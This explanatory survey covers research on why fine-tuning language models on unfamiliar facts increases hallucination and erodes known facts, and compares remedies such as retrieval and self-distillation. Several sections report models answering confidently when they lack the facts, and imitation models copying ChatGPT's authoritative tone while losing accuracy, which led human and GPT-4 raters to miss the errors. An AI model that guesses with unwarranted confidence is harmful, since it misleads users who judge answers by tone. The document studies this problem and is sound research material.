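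Their experiment used only one model, PaLM 2-S, which they acknowledge as its main limitation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues have since reproduced the loss of facts on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, 2026), so it isn't limited to PaLM 2-S.

### Stopping early and leaving facts out

The first remedy is to stop training once accuracy on a set of development questions peaks. This takes little effort, but it works best when there is only one task to monitor. Gekhman and colleagues point out that an assistant learns many tasks at once, and the best time to stop may differ between them.

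Developers can also remove the unknown examples. In the experiments with PaLM 2-S, this gave the same accuracy as early stopping on the full dataset, and longer training then did little harm. Finding the unknown examples is difficult, however. Gekhman and colleagues had to generate more than 15 million answers, 170 per question, to classify their data, and their method works only where a short answer is plainly right or wrong. An instruction dataset with long answers needs a different procedure, such as checking and rewriting each answer claim by claim. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 aligned their instruction data with what the model had learned in pre-training.

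After fine-tuning on the half-and-half dataset with the unknown answers replaced by "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, wrong answers dropped from 57% to about 22%, but correct answers also dropped, from 43% to about 36%. Accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8% after 50 epochs, so the relabelled examples no longer caused the decline that came with longer training.

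The safe number of epochs depends on the model and the data. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found serious damage after only three. They invented biographies, each with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university, to control what the model knew. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B some of the biographies through further pre-training, held others back, and then fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes. When every example for one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. It also lost accuracy on the other attributes and on EntityQuestions. The model needed about 20 epochs to learn most of the new facts, so much of this damage probably came before it had learned them.

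Dang and colleagues also found that the overall share of new facts in a dataset poorly predicts the harm. They replaced between 5% and 100% of the examples for one attribute with unknown ones. When the remaining known examples stayed in the data, accuracy declined gradually at first and dropped sharply only once unknown examples predominated. When they removed those known examples, even a small number of unknown ones did severe harm. They saw the same pattern when they repeated the test with real questions from EntityQuestions. A dataset made up almost entirely of known facts can therefore still do harm if everything it contains on one subject, such as birth years, is new. Adding a small amount of known material late in training substantially reduced the damage.

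### Fine-tuning on an organisation's own documents

Leaving out new facts doesn't help an organisation that is fine-tuning a model to add them. A company may want an assistant that knows its products, manuals or procedures, and the names of its products and functions are likely to be new to the model. The experiments with PaLM 2-S measured the damage to old facts but did not test whether the model could use the new ones in other contexts, which is a much higher standard than answering a training question correctly after 50 repetitions.

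In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) tested this using 1,260 question-answer pairs on the documentation of Lamini, a software library for building language models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, an assistant from 2023, by training added parameters, equal to 1.16% of the total, for four epochs.

On ordinary test questions, the fine-tuned model seemed to have learned the material. GPT-4 rated 43.9% of its answers correct, another 37.8% correct with extra details, and 18.4% wrong. But the test questions closely resembled the training questions. The model's answers also averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the reference answers, which gave it more chances to make unsupported claims. On 38 harder questions that each combined information from two other questions, 24% of the answers were wrong. For example, when asked whether Lamini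 could process audio and video, the model answered that it could, but according to the reference answer, video would need additional tools.

Porwal and colleagues then looked at 39 function and parameter names that were probably new to the model. They divided them into 23 whose names gave away their purpose, such as "add_data" and "cancel_job", and 16 whose names did not, such as "test_cache". Each name had to pass one test before it went on to the next:

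| Test | Descriptive names | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what the function does | 20 of 23 | 3 of 16 |
| Name the function for a given task | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Pick it out from similar invented names | 1 of 9 | none left |
| Recognise its likeness to a function in another product | 0 of 1 | none left |

The first row suggests that the model was working out descriptions from the names. It correctly described 87% of the functions with descriptive names, but only 19% of the others. When it had to choose between the real name and similar invented ones, it usually chose an invented one. Only one function, "filter_fn", reached the last test. The model agreed that this function and one from another company both filter data, then denied that they had anything in common.

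This is limited evidence about fine-tuning in general. The model was small and three years old, and the dataset was tiny. The researchers had no official descriptions of the functions, so they used summaries that the original chat model wrote from the relevant training examples. They also didn't give the original model the same tests without those examples, so the results don't show how much fine-tuning improved its answers. But the setup is realistic for a small organisation with a modest collection of documents, and the results show how a model can do well on questions like those in its training data and still guess when a user asks about the same facts differently.

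### Looking facts up instead

The main alternative to fine-tuning is retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval. The organisation keeps its documents in a searchable store. When a user asks a question, software finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model's parameters don't change, so it can't lose what it learned in training, and the organisation can replace an outdated document without further training.

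Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, compared fine-tuning with retrieval on events after the models' pre-training. They had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles about events in the United States between August and November 2023, and kept 910 after checking. They then continued pre-training three models with 7 billion parameters on the plain text of the articles, rather than on questions and answers. In a second version, they added ten paraphrases of every passage. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

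| Accuracy (%) | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the articles | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Fine-tuned on articles and paraphrases | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| Original model with retrieval | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the articles, with retrieval | 81.0 | 32.6 | 82.0 |

Fine-tuning on the articles barely helped two of the models and pushed Llama 2 below chance. Paraphrases helped all three, and accuracy rose steadily with their number. Ovadia and colleagues suggest that a model has to be trained on many different wordings of a new fact before it can use it. Even with paraphrases, fine-tuning scored far below retrieval. Fine-tuning also made the models worse at using retrieved passages. Llama 2 fine-tuned without paraphrases scored lower with the passages in its prompt than the original model did without them.

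The test favored retrieval because the questions came from the same passages that the software searched. Retrieval's advantage was smaller on five subjects from the MMLU exam, where most of the material was not new. Without worked examples in the prompt, Mistral's anatomy score rose from 55.6% to 57.0% with fine-tuning and to 68.1% with retrieval. Retrieval with the original model beat fine-tuning alone in 28 of the 30 combinations of model, subject and prompt format.

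### Newer results, mostly from medicine

Medical researchers have often compared the two methods because hallucinated answers can harm patients, a risk noted in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*. The paper also cites reports that Med-PaLM, a Google model fine-tuned for health care, produced incorrect or inappropriate content.

Results with small open models broadly agree with those of Ovadia and colleagues. In *Medical LLMs*, Pingua, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five such models on MedQuAD, a collection of 47,457 medical questions and answers. For most of the models, retrieval did better than fine-tuning alone, both by itself and combined with fine-tuning. The scores measured how closely an answer resembled the reference in wording or meaning. An answer with one wrong dose could still score well, so the scores are weak evidence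 about hallucination.

The best recent result for fine-tuning comes from the Mayo Clinic. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a far more capable model than those in the earlier comparisons, for 20 epochs on 450 questions and answers about recovery after surgery. Three clinicians, who did not know which system had produced which answer, then assessed responses to 150 new queries. The original model answered 68% correctly, the fine-tuned model 92.7%, the original with retrieval 91.3%, and the fine-tuned model with retrieval 97.3%.

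Much of that improvement may have nothing to do with new facts. Thirty of the queries were deliberately unrelated to surgery, and the right response was to decline them. The original model, unlike the others, wasn't told to do so. Those 30 queries could account for up to 20 of the roughly 25 points between the original and the fine-tuned model. They and the 20 emergency queries also appeared word for word in the data the researchers used to choose the final version of the model. On medical questions within its remit, only the model that combined fine-tuning with retrieval was significantly more accurate than the original. A general model has probably already learned most standard advice on wounds and painkillers, which would make these training examples "known" in the sense of Gekhman and colleagues. The test also didn't cover other areas of medicine, so it couldn't show whether the model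 had lost facts there.

*MedHallu* (2025) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuned models hallucinated less than general-purpose ones. This can be consistent with the experiments on new facts, because fine-tuning on known facts improves accuracy, as the maybe known examples showed. A specialist model can therefore be more accurate overall even if the new facts in its training data made it less accurate in some cases.

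Retrieval still helps after fine-tuning if it finds the right material. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* tested four models already fine-tuned for medicine. Ordinary online retrieval left their average accuracy at 67%, but a system that searched and reasoned in several steps raised it to 75%.

Outside medicine, *Towards sustainable AI knowledge-base assistants in computer science education* reports on a course assistant that answered 52.3% of 300 questions correctly without retrieval and 66.6% with it. Two fine-tuned versions with retrieval reached 69.8% and 78.6%. They used different underlying models but were compared with the same baseline, so at least one of the gains reflects a change of model as well as fine-tuning.

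Retrieval can reduce hallucinations, but it can also make answers worse. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes one study in which retrieval eliminated hallucinations about the contrast agents used in radiology, and another in which it reduced hallucinations about public health by more than 40%. In a third study, on antibiotics to prevent heart infections, retrieval made almost no difference to one commercial model and lowered the accuracy of two others. Retrieval avoids overwriting what the model learned in training, but an organisation that uses it still has to check whether the retrieved passages improve the answers.

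## Why learning new facts damages old ones

A model that learns where an unfamiliar town is may start to get the location of Milan wrong, even though the two facts are unrelated. Kaplan and colleagues set out three possible explanations for this loss and designed an experiment to tell them apart.

### Three explanations

The loss could come from a learned habit of guessing. According to Schulman, SFT on unknown examples teaches a model to answer without having the facts, and the model may then guess even when it does have them. If so, unknown examples should do about the same damage regardless of topic.

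Limited storage could also cause the damage. A model has a fixed number of parameters, and once they hold nearly as many facts as they can, new facts may push out old ones. If so, the model should forget more old facts as it learns more new ones, and this should affect old facts of every kind.

The third explanation is that similar entities interfere with each other. A model represents similar things in similar ways, so a change that corrects the answer for one town also shifts the answers for similar towns. If so, new facts about things unlike anything the model knows should do little harm, however many there are.

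More than one of these explanations could be true, and an ordinary fine-tuning experiment can't separate them. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024), LLaMA-7B answered 33.0% of questions correctly after fine-tuning on known facts, 29.3% after a mixture and 27.55% after unknown facts. The paper presents this as confirmation of Schulman's claim, but limited storage or interference would produce the same ranking. A better test has to vary only how much the new entities resemble old ones, while keeping the number of new facts and the practice at answering the same.

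### When the loss sets in

Kaplan and colleagues first reproduced the effect by fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown questions from EntityQuestions. The questions asked which country a place is in, what the capital of a place is, and which language or country a work comes from. They then tested the model on other highly known questions of the same four kinds, which they had held out of training.

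In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out questions peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the new facts, and accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%. Accuracy levelled off once the model had learned them. When Kaplan and colleagues left the new facts out of the training data, held-out accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with losses of 11 to 12 points.

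Accuracy fell more on facts that the base model recalled only sometimes. On held-out "maybe known" questions, it fell by about 21 points in the small model and 18 to 19 in the two larger ones. Accuracy on weakly known facts started at about 15% and stayed near 14% after training on the full mixture, but dropped to 4 or 5% after training on highly known facts alone. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easily recalled facts makes harder ones less accessible. Leaving out new facts therefore protects what a model knows well, but the model can still lose some facts it recalls only occasionally.

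### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

For the main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each a real country at random. They made some names by recombining tokens from real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place is in, and they varied the number of new facts from 1,000 to a million.

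The model learned all the invented facts in both versions. With a million city-like names, accuracy on held-out real facts fell by 39 points. With identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale.

A general habit of answering can't easily explain this difference, because both versions gave the model the same practice at stating countries it hadn't already learned. A simple storage limit doesn't explain it either, since a million identifiers also need space. Kaplan and colleagues then replaced the real countries with invented ones or random labels. City-like names still caused losses of 38 to 41 points, and identifiers about 4, so the damage depended on the place name and hardly at all on the kind of answer.

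They also created two intermediate versions by replacing one or two tokens in each city-like name with pieces of identifiers. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. They measured resemblance by the cosine similarity between the base model's vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the average similarity to real cities in the last layer, before fine-tuning, and the loss after the model had learned 10,000 new facts.

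| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rises at every step, so it depends on how close the resemblance is, not just on whether a name looks like a city. The similarities come from the base model, so fine-tuning can't have created them.

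The experiment rules out a habit that applies to every question, but the model could still have learned narrower habits. For example, it might learn to give an arbitrary country for anything that looks like a city, and separately for anything that starts with "Loc_". Only the first habit would affect Milan. Narrow habits like these are hard to tell apart from interference, because in both explanations the model treats similar names alike.

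The invented names may also exaggerate the damage. Real place names contain clues to their country, such as "-burg" for Germany, and a model probably uses them. Training on a million random pairings teaches it that these clues are useless. Real towns that a model doesn't know mostly have names that fit their countries, so learning about them may do less harm.

### Why resemblance matters

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as an associative memory, a store that pairs each subject with an answer. The subject's vector is the key. Given a key, the store returns a score for every possible answer, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. If two keys are similar, changing the answer stored under one also changes the scores returned for the other.

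Suppose the model trains on a new fact with key k_new and answer a. The score of any answer y for an old subject then changes by

δ_y = η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of a training step, and u_y and u_a are the vectors of the two answers. The vector ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer for the new subject. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way.

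The first part of the formula, the answer term, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from each answer. It shrinks as the model learns the new fact. The second part, the overlap between the two subjects, determines how much of that push affects the old fact.

Suppose that for Milan the model gives Italy a score of 6 and Greece a score of 4, and that it then learns that Bergadena is in Greece. If the answer term for Greece is 0.05 and the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.035. One such step changes nothing visible. After 58 similar steps with other city-like names, Greece overtakes Italy, and the model gives the wrong country for Milan. With an overlap of 0.01, the same change would take more than 4,000 steps. (The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out changes to Italy's score.)

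In practice the new facts involve many countries, so their effects on Milan partly cancel out. What remains grows roughly with the square root of the number of facts. For M new facts, Kaplan and colleagues define the accumulated overlap S as M times the average squared overlap with the old subject. The probability of forgetting then rises with

η √(S/d) ÷ m

where d is the number of dimensions of the vectors and m is the margin, the lead of the correct answer over its closest rival before fine-tuning. Italy's margin in the example is 2. A small margin makes a fact easier to lose, which would explain why the model lost more of the facts it recalled only sometimes.

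Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the formula ranks conditions by how much damage they do, but even the ranking is wrong if one uses the similarities from the table. A million identifiers with an overlap of 0.45 give an S of at least 202,500, while 10,000 city-like names can't give more than 10,000. The identifiers should have done more harm, yet they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names. The similarity in the last layer probably includes a component that all names share and that has little to do with interference.

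The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, but Kaplan and colleagues found that they move. The vectors of held-out places drifted by about 5% in the first epoch, whichever names the model was learning. The drift stopped there when the model was learning identifiers, but continued to about 11% when it was learning city-like names. The vectors of old places also moved away from those of new ones, as if displaced by them. The formula is therefore a simplified account of how resemblance leads to forgetting, and the four-step series remains the best evidence that it does.

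### Keeping new facts out

A developer who only wants a model to learn a format can try to stop it from learning new facts. In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. Earlier research suggested that much of a model's factual knowledge is in the feed-forward parts, so Kaplan and colleagues froze some groups of parameters and trained the rest.

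| Parameters trained | New facts learned (%) | Held-out known facts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward, output side only | 8.6 | 91.8 |
| Feed-forward, input side only | 24.2 | 88.3 |
| All feed-forward | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| All parameters | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| All parameters, no unknown examples | – | 95.8 |

With attention-only training, the model learned the task and answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly, but it learned almost none of the new facts and lost few old ones. In the rows in between, the model lost more old facts as it learned a larger share of the new ones, which suggests that attention-only training preserves old facts because the model doesn't learn the new ones.

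This remedy may not work unchanged in larger models. Kaplan and colleagues write that in their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention parameters did not protect old facts, and they had to train just one of the four matrices in each attention block. The figures in the table come from the smaller model.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

When the model does need the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation. They train the model for one epoch on known questions and save a frozen copy. They then continue training on known and unknown questions together, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions:

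L = L_task + λ · KL(copy ‖ model)

L_task is the usual SFT loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the copy's and is zero when they are identical. The weight λ was 1.

Suppose the frozen copy gives Greece a probability of 10% for Bergadena. Under ordinary SFT, the loss is lowest at 100%, so training keeps raising the probability toward that level. With the penalty, the loss is lowest at (1 + 0.1) ÷ 2, or 55%, leaving aside a temperature setting that Kaplan and colleagues also used. Greece is then the most likely answer, so the model has learned the fact, but training stops raising its probability much sooner. Every other country keeps half of its earlier probability, so their order stays the same.

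Self-distillation reduced forgetting of held-out facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under standard SFT. On the two larger models, it removed about 80% of the forgetting.

Methods that restrict changes to the parameters themselves did much worse. Kaplan and colleagues tried four, including LoRA. At settings that still let the model learn over 90% of the new facts, held-out accuracy was between 80.4% and 83.4%, compared with 90.8% for self-distillation. With a stronger restriction, one method reached 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

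The associative-memory account suggests a reason for the difference: the damage comes from wrong answers becoming more likely relative to right ones. The KL penalty acts on this directly, while a limit on parameter changes treats all changes alike. In a test with 10,000 city-like names, applying the penalty to only the 76 most likely tokens at each position cut the loss from about 10 points to about 3. Applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect. Self-distillation also kept the drift of the old places' vectors near 5%, the level Kaplan and colleagues had found with identifiers.

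They then tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where facts appear within ordinary instructions and answers. They used another language model to find the examples that contained facts and turn those facts into questions. The base model reliably answered 229 of these questions. To measure the quality of answers, they had the same judge compare each model's responses to 200 instructions with reference responses.

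| Model | Responses preferred (%) | Known facts correct at end of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| Standard SFT | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

The remedies helped here too, but the effect was smaller and the test less precise. Standard SFT ended only about six questions below the base model. It fell 7.4 points, or 17 questions, from its peak of 86.9% after the third epoch, a score neither remedy reached. Stopping SFT after that epoch would have preserved the facts just as well as the remedies did, although response quality peaked an epoch later. Self-distillation's lead of 1.8 points in preferred responses is within the normal variation between runs.

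### Lost, or only out of reach

A model that gives a wrong answer about Milan may still store the right one. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may damage recall without erasing the fact, and several experiments suggest this.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that fine-tuning on true but poorly stored facts does harm even when the model saw all of them in pre-training. For example, when asked for the occupation of Edwin Wallock, an obscure actor, the model can use what it has stored about him, or it can ignore the name and give a common occupation. If it has stored little about him, ignoring the name predicts the answer better, and fine-tuning strengthens that tendency.

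In a proof for a single-layer transformer, each training example shifts attention towards either the name or the type of question, whichever better predicts the answer. The shift affects all questions of that type, so training on many poorly stored facts can draw attention away from names whose facts are well stored. Training on well-stored facts shifts attention back. The stored associations don't change in the proof, so the model still has the facts it fails to give.

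To test this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, Ghosal and colleagues built two training sets with the same answers. Every question about a country had the answer "USA", every one about a sport "soccer" and every one about an occupation "actor". The questions in one set were about well-known subjects, and those in the other were about obscure ones. The test questions all had different answers, so a model that ignored the names would get them wrong. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones, and the second model attended less to the names. The advantage of training on well-known subjects was largest on test questions about less well-known ones.

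This is a more specific version of the habit explanation, and it seems to conflict with the results for identifiers. The model associates nothing with "Loc_fcfb46ee", so training on such identifiers should also have taught it to ignore names. The results may differ because Ghosal and colleagues used only one answer for each type of question, so the model could always answer correctly while ignoring the name. Kaplan and colleagues spread their answers evenly over many countries, so the model had to use the name.

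Dang and colleagues also found that attention to names and accuracy both fell as the share of unknown facts rose. Adding a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to the original reduced the damage, both on questions of the type that had contained new facts and on EntityQuestions. On EntityQuestions, however, attention to names dropped even further than without the penalty, so reduced attention to names can't be the whole cause of the damage.

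Dang and colleagues also found more damage when test questions were worded like the training questions. The model learned new facts through one reasoning task, such as whether a person's birth year is odd, and was then tested on known people with variants of that task. Accuracy fell by 18.8% on variants with the same meaning and nearly the same words, and by 16.6% on variants with similar words but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even. It fell by only 6.7% when the meaning was the same but the wording was different. Shared words mattered far more than shared meaning, which fits the finding that names built from pieces of real ones do the most harm.

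The best evidence that old facts survive comes from an experiment in reversing the damage. Researchers trained a model only on unknown facts, then at the end added known examples equal to 20% of the data. Accuracy on other known facts returned almost to the level of a model trained entirely on known facts. It also recovered substantially for types of fact that were missing from the added examples. The model had not seen the test facts again, so most of them must still have been in its parameters.

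Recall can return without any such help. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a model trained only on new invented biographies lost its recall of the old ones, then regained it, before slower changes caused a lasting loss. A different choice of new answers produced steady forgetting instead. In a pre-trained language model, recall recovered only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, in small transformers trained on artificial grammars, fine-tuning quickly suppressed the old behaviour, but the information behind it deteriorated only after much longer training.

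Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) argue in *How do language models learn facts?* that learning new facts damages the stored associations themselves. They trained a model with 44 million parameters on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people. Within a few hundred steps, its knowledge of the original people collapsed, although it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial collapse. The model's attention patterns changed very little, and a small network without attention showed the same behaviour, so Zucchet and colleagues attribute the loss to the feed-forward layers.

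The disagreement with Dang and colleagues about attention may come from the training format. Zucchet and colleagues used biographies in both stages, so the model could keep attending to names in the same way. Dang and colleagues switched from biographies to questions, so their model had to learn what to attend to in a new kind of text. Attention may therefore account for more of the damage in ordinary instruction tuning, where the format also changes.

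### Guesses about things the model never knew

Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning, so their experiments measure lost facts. They didn't test whether learning about Bergadena makes a model more likely to invent a country for another town it has never come across. Their evidence against the habit explanation therefore doesn't apply to guesses about things the model never knew. The experiments in which Kang and colleagues changed the answers to unfamiliar questions are more relevant to those guesses, and they support the idea of a learned habit.

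However, some of the overconfidence precedes fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model during pre-training on people who were not in the data. Early in training, it predicted each university or birthplace as often as it occurred among people in general, which was the best it could do without information about the individual. As soon as it began to learn facts about individuals in the data, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people outside it, though with less confidence than for those in the data.

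An associative memory would behave similarly. It returns scores for any key, even one it has never stored, based on the stored keys that overlap with that key. An unfamiliar name would then retrieve details of people with similar names. Kaplan and colleagues don't apply their model to this case, but it suggests that overlap between similar names could contribute to both kinds of hallucination.

Interference can explain why Greece overtakes Italy in the model's scores for Milan, but not why the model expresses no doubt when the two scores are almost equal. Neither remedy addresses this. Self-distillation keeps the model close to a copy that has already been trained for an epoch to answer every question, and attention-only training uses the same answers as standard SFT. Unless the training data also includes refusals, a model trained either way may still answer correctly that Milan is in Italy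 but make up an answer when asked which country an unfamiliar town is in.

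## Training on a stronger model's answers

When a large model writes the training answers for a smaller one, some answers will contain facts the smaller model never learned. Many developers of open models took this risk in 2023 by fine-tuning much smaller models on answers from ChatGPT or a similar model, which cost far less than paying people to write answers. Training on another model's answers is a form of distillation, in which a student model is trained to behave like its teacher.

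### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

The procedure came from Self-Instruct, in which Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 extend a list of handwritten tasks and supply the answers. Guided by 31 examples, GPT-3 also labeled some new instructions as classification tasks, which have a small set of possible answers. For those, it generated the answer before the input. The software discarded near-duplicates, instructions that mentioned images or other things a text model can't handle, and examples that gave different answers to the same input.

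None of these filters checks whether an answer is true. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task and 79% of the inputs suited the instructions, but only 54% of the examples had no faults. Even so, GPT-3 followed instructions much better after training on this data. Wang and colleagues suggest that a faulty answer in the right format can still teach a model how to respond.

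Improving the training answers helped more than adding more of them. Human ratings of the model's responses to 252 new instructions hardly improved once the training data passed 16,000 instructions. But when text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, rewrote all the training answers, the model trained on them did 10% better.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used the same teacher for a much smaller student in *Alpaca*. They started from the same 175 handwritten tasks and had text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on this data in three hours for less than $100. Five of the student authors compared Alpaca's answers with the teacher's without knowing which model had written each. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the teacher's 89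 times.

Despite this near tie, Taori and colleagues warned that Alpaca hallucinated often, even compared with text-davinci-003. It gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city, which Dodoma replaced as capital in 1974. They also listed toxic language and stereotypes among its faults. They published a few examples but no error rates, and they didn't report what LLaMA answered about Tanzania before fine-tuning, so the mistake could have come from LLaMA. They later took the public demo offline, citing its cost and their weak content filters.

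### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

Other groups made similar claims. Vicuna's developers put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training imitations of ChatGPT from GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA.

The study used a broad dataset and a narrow one. The broad set contained about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord servers. The narrow set contained 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

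About 70 crowdworkers compared answers from models trained on the broad set with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, again without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Accuracy on Natural Questions gave a different picture:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B (%) | LLaMA 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad | 10 | 15 |
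| Narrow | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on the broad data made both models less accurate, while training on the much smaller, narrow set closed more than half of the gap between the 13B model and ChatGPT. A set of 6,000 examples can't contain many of the facts in the test, so this improvement probably came mostly from practice at recalling facts and stating them briefly.

The test's exact-match scoring may account for some of the losses with the broad data, but it can't explain why the models gained so little from ChatGPT's answers. The test accepted only answers that matched the reference exactly, so a model that had learned to chat could lose points by giving a correct answer in too many words. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a conflict between conversational training and the format of the tests. But the broad data also didn't improve scores on MMLU, where the model only has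 to choose an option, or on a programming test. Using a larger base model improved scores on all three tests.

Their style, meanwhile, moved steadily towards ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's to the same prompts. The last column of the table shows the same comparison between two ChatGPT answers, which gives a practical upper limit on similarity.

| Measure | Base LLaMA | 20 million training tokens | 150 million training tokens | ChatGPT again |
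|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Training on more than the smallest amount of data in the table didn't make the model sound more authoritative. This is probably because almost every training answer has an authoritative tone, while a fact about one film or chemical may appear only once.

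As Gudibande and colleagues added imitation data, the models also produced less toxic output on prompts designed to provoke offensive text, because they learned to avoid or decline such requests, as ChatGPT did. A model can learn to refuse politely without learning anything about the subject, so the same training can make it both less toxic and less accurate.

### Why raters missed the errors

Gudibande and colleagues asked ChatGPT and their best imitation model how actor-critic, a family of reinforcement-learning methods, improves on an older method called REINFORCE. Both answers began with an overview, listed the differences and ended with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct. The imitation model's answer described standard REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, though it has no critic, and the answer's other substantive claims were also wrong. Readers would have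 had to know the subject already or look it up to prefer ChatGPT's answer for its accuracy.

People who can't check an answer often judge it by its tone, which can work reasonably well with human experts. Suppose experts are right 90% of the time when they sound sure and 50% of the time when they hesitate. A listener can then use their tone to decide how much to trust an answer. This doesn't work with a model that sounds sure in 98% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. The listener may still assume that a confident answer from the model is 90% likely to be right, as it would be from an expert, when it is much less reliable.

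Using GPT-4 as the judge didn't solve the problem. Its ratings followed the same pattern as the crowdworkers', although they favored ChatGPT slightly more often. Both sets of ratings soon stopped rising as the imitation data grew, and neither showed the loss of accuracy on Natural Questions. Developers who chose training data by such ratings could therefore have made a model less accurate without noticing. The near tie between Alpaca and its teacher has the same weakness, because the five students judged overall quality and didn't check facts.

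### When the teacher knows more than the student

Imitation data differs from a model's own text in style, length, topic and factual content. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tried to isolate the effect of the facts. They asked LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B the same questions from TriviaQA and made a training set from each model's replies. For each question, they used the correct answer as the training answer if the model had replied correctly, and "I don't know" if it hadn't. They then fine-tuned the 7B model on its own set and, separately, on the 13B model's set.

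The larger model's set contained answers to questions that the 7B model had got wrong. If training on such answers teaches a model to guess, the second version should hallucinate more. It gave 44% to 234% more wrong answers after each of the five training epochs, and 125% more on average. But it also gave more correct answers. The table shows the average counts over the five epochs, out of 17,524 test questions.

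| Source of the training set | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7B model itself | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| The 13B model | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

The second version answered 1,574 more questions and got half of them right. The share of its answers that were wrong rose from 9% to 16%. Wee and Baghdadi consider their hypothesis confirmed, but there is a simpler explanation. The 13B model made fewer mistakes, so its training set contained fewer refusals. A model trained on fewer refusals will refuse less often, so it answers harder questions and makes more errors.

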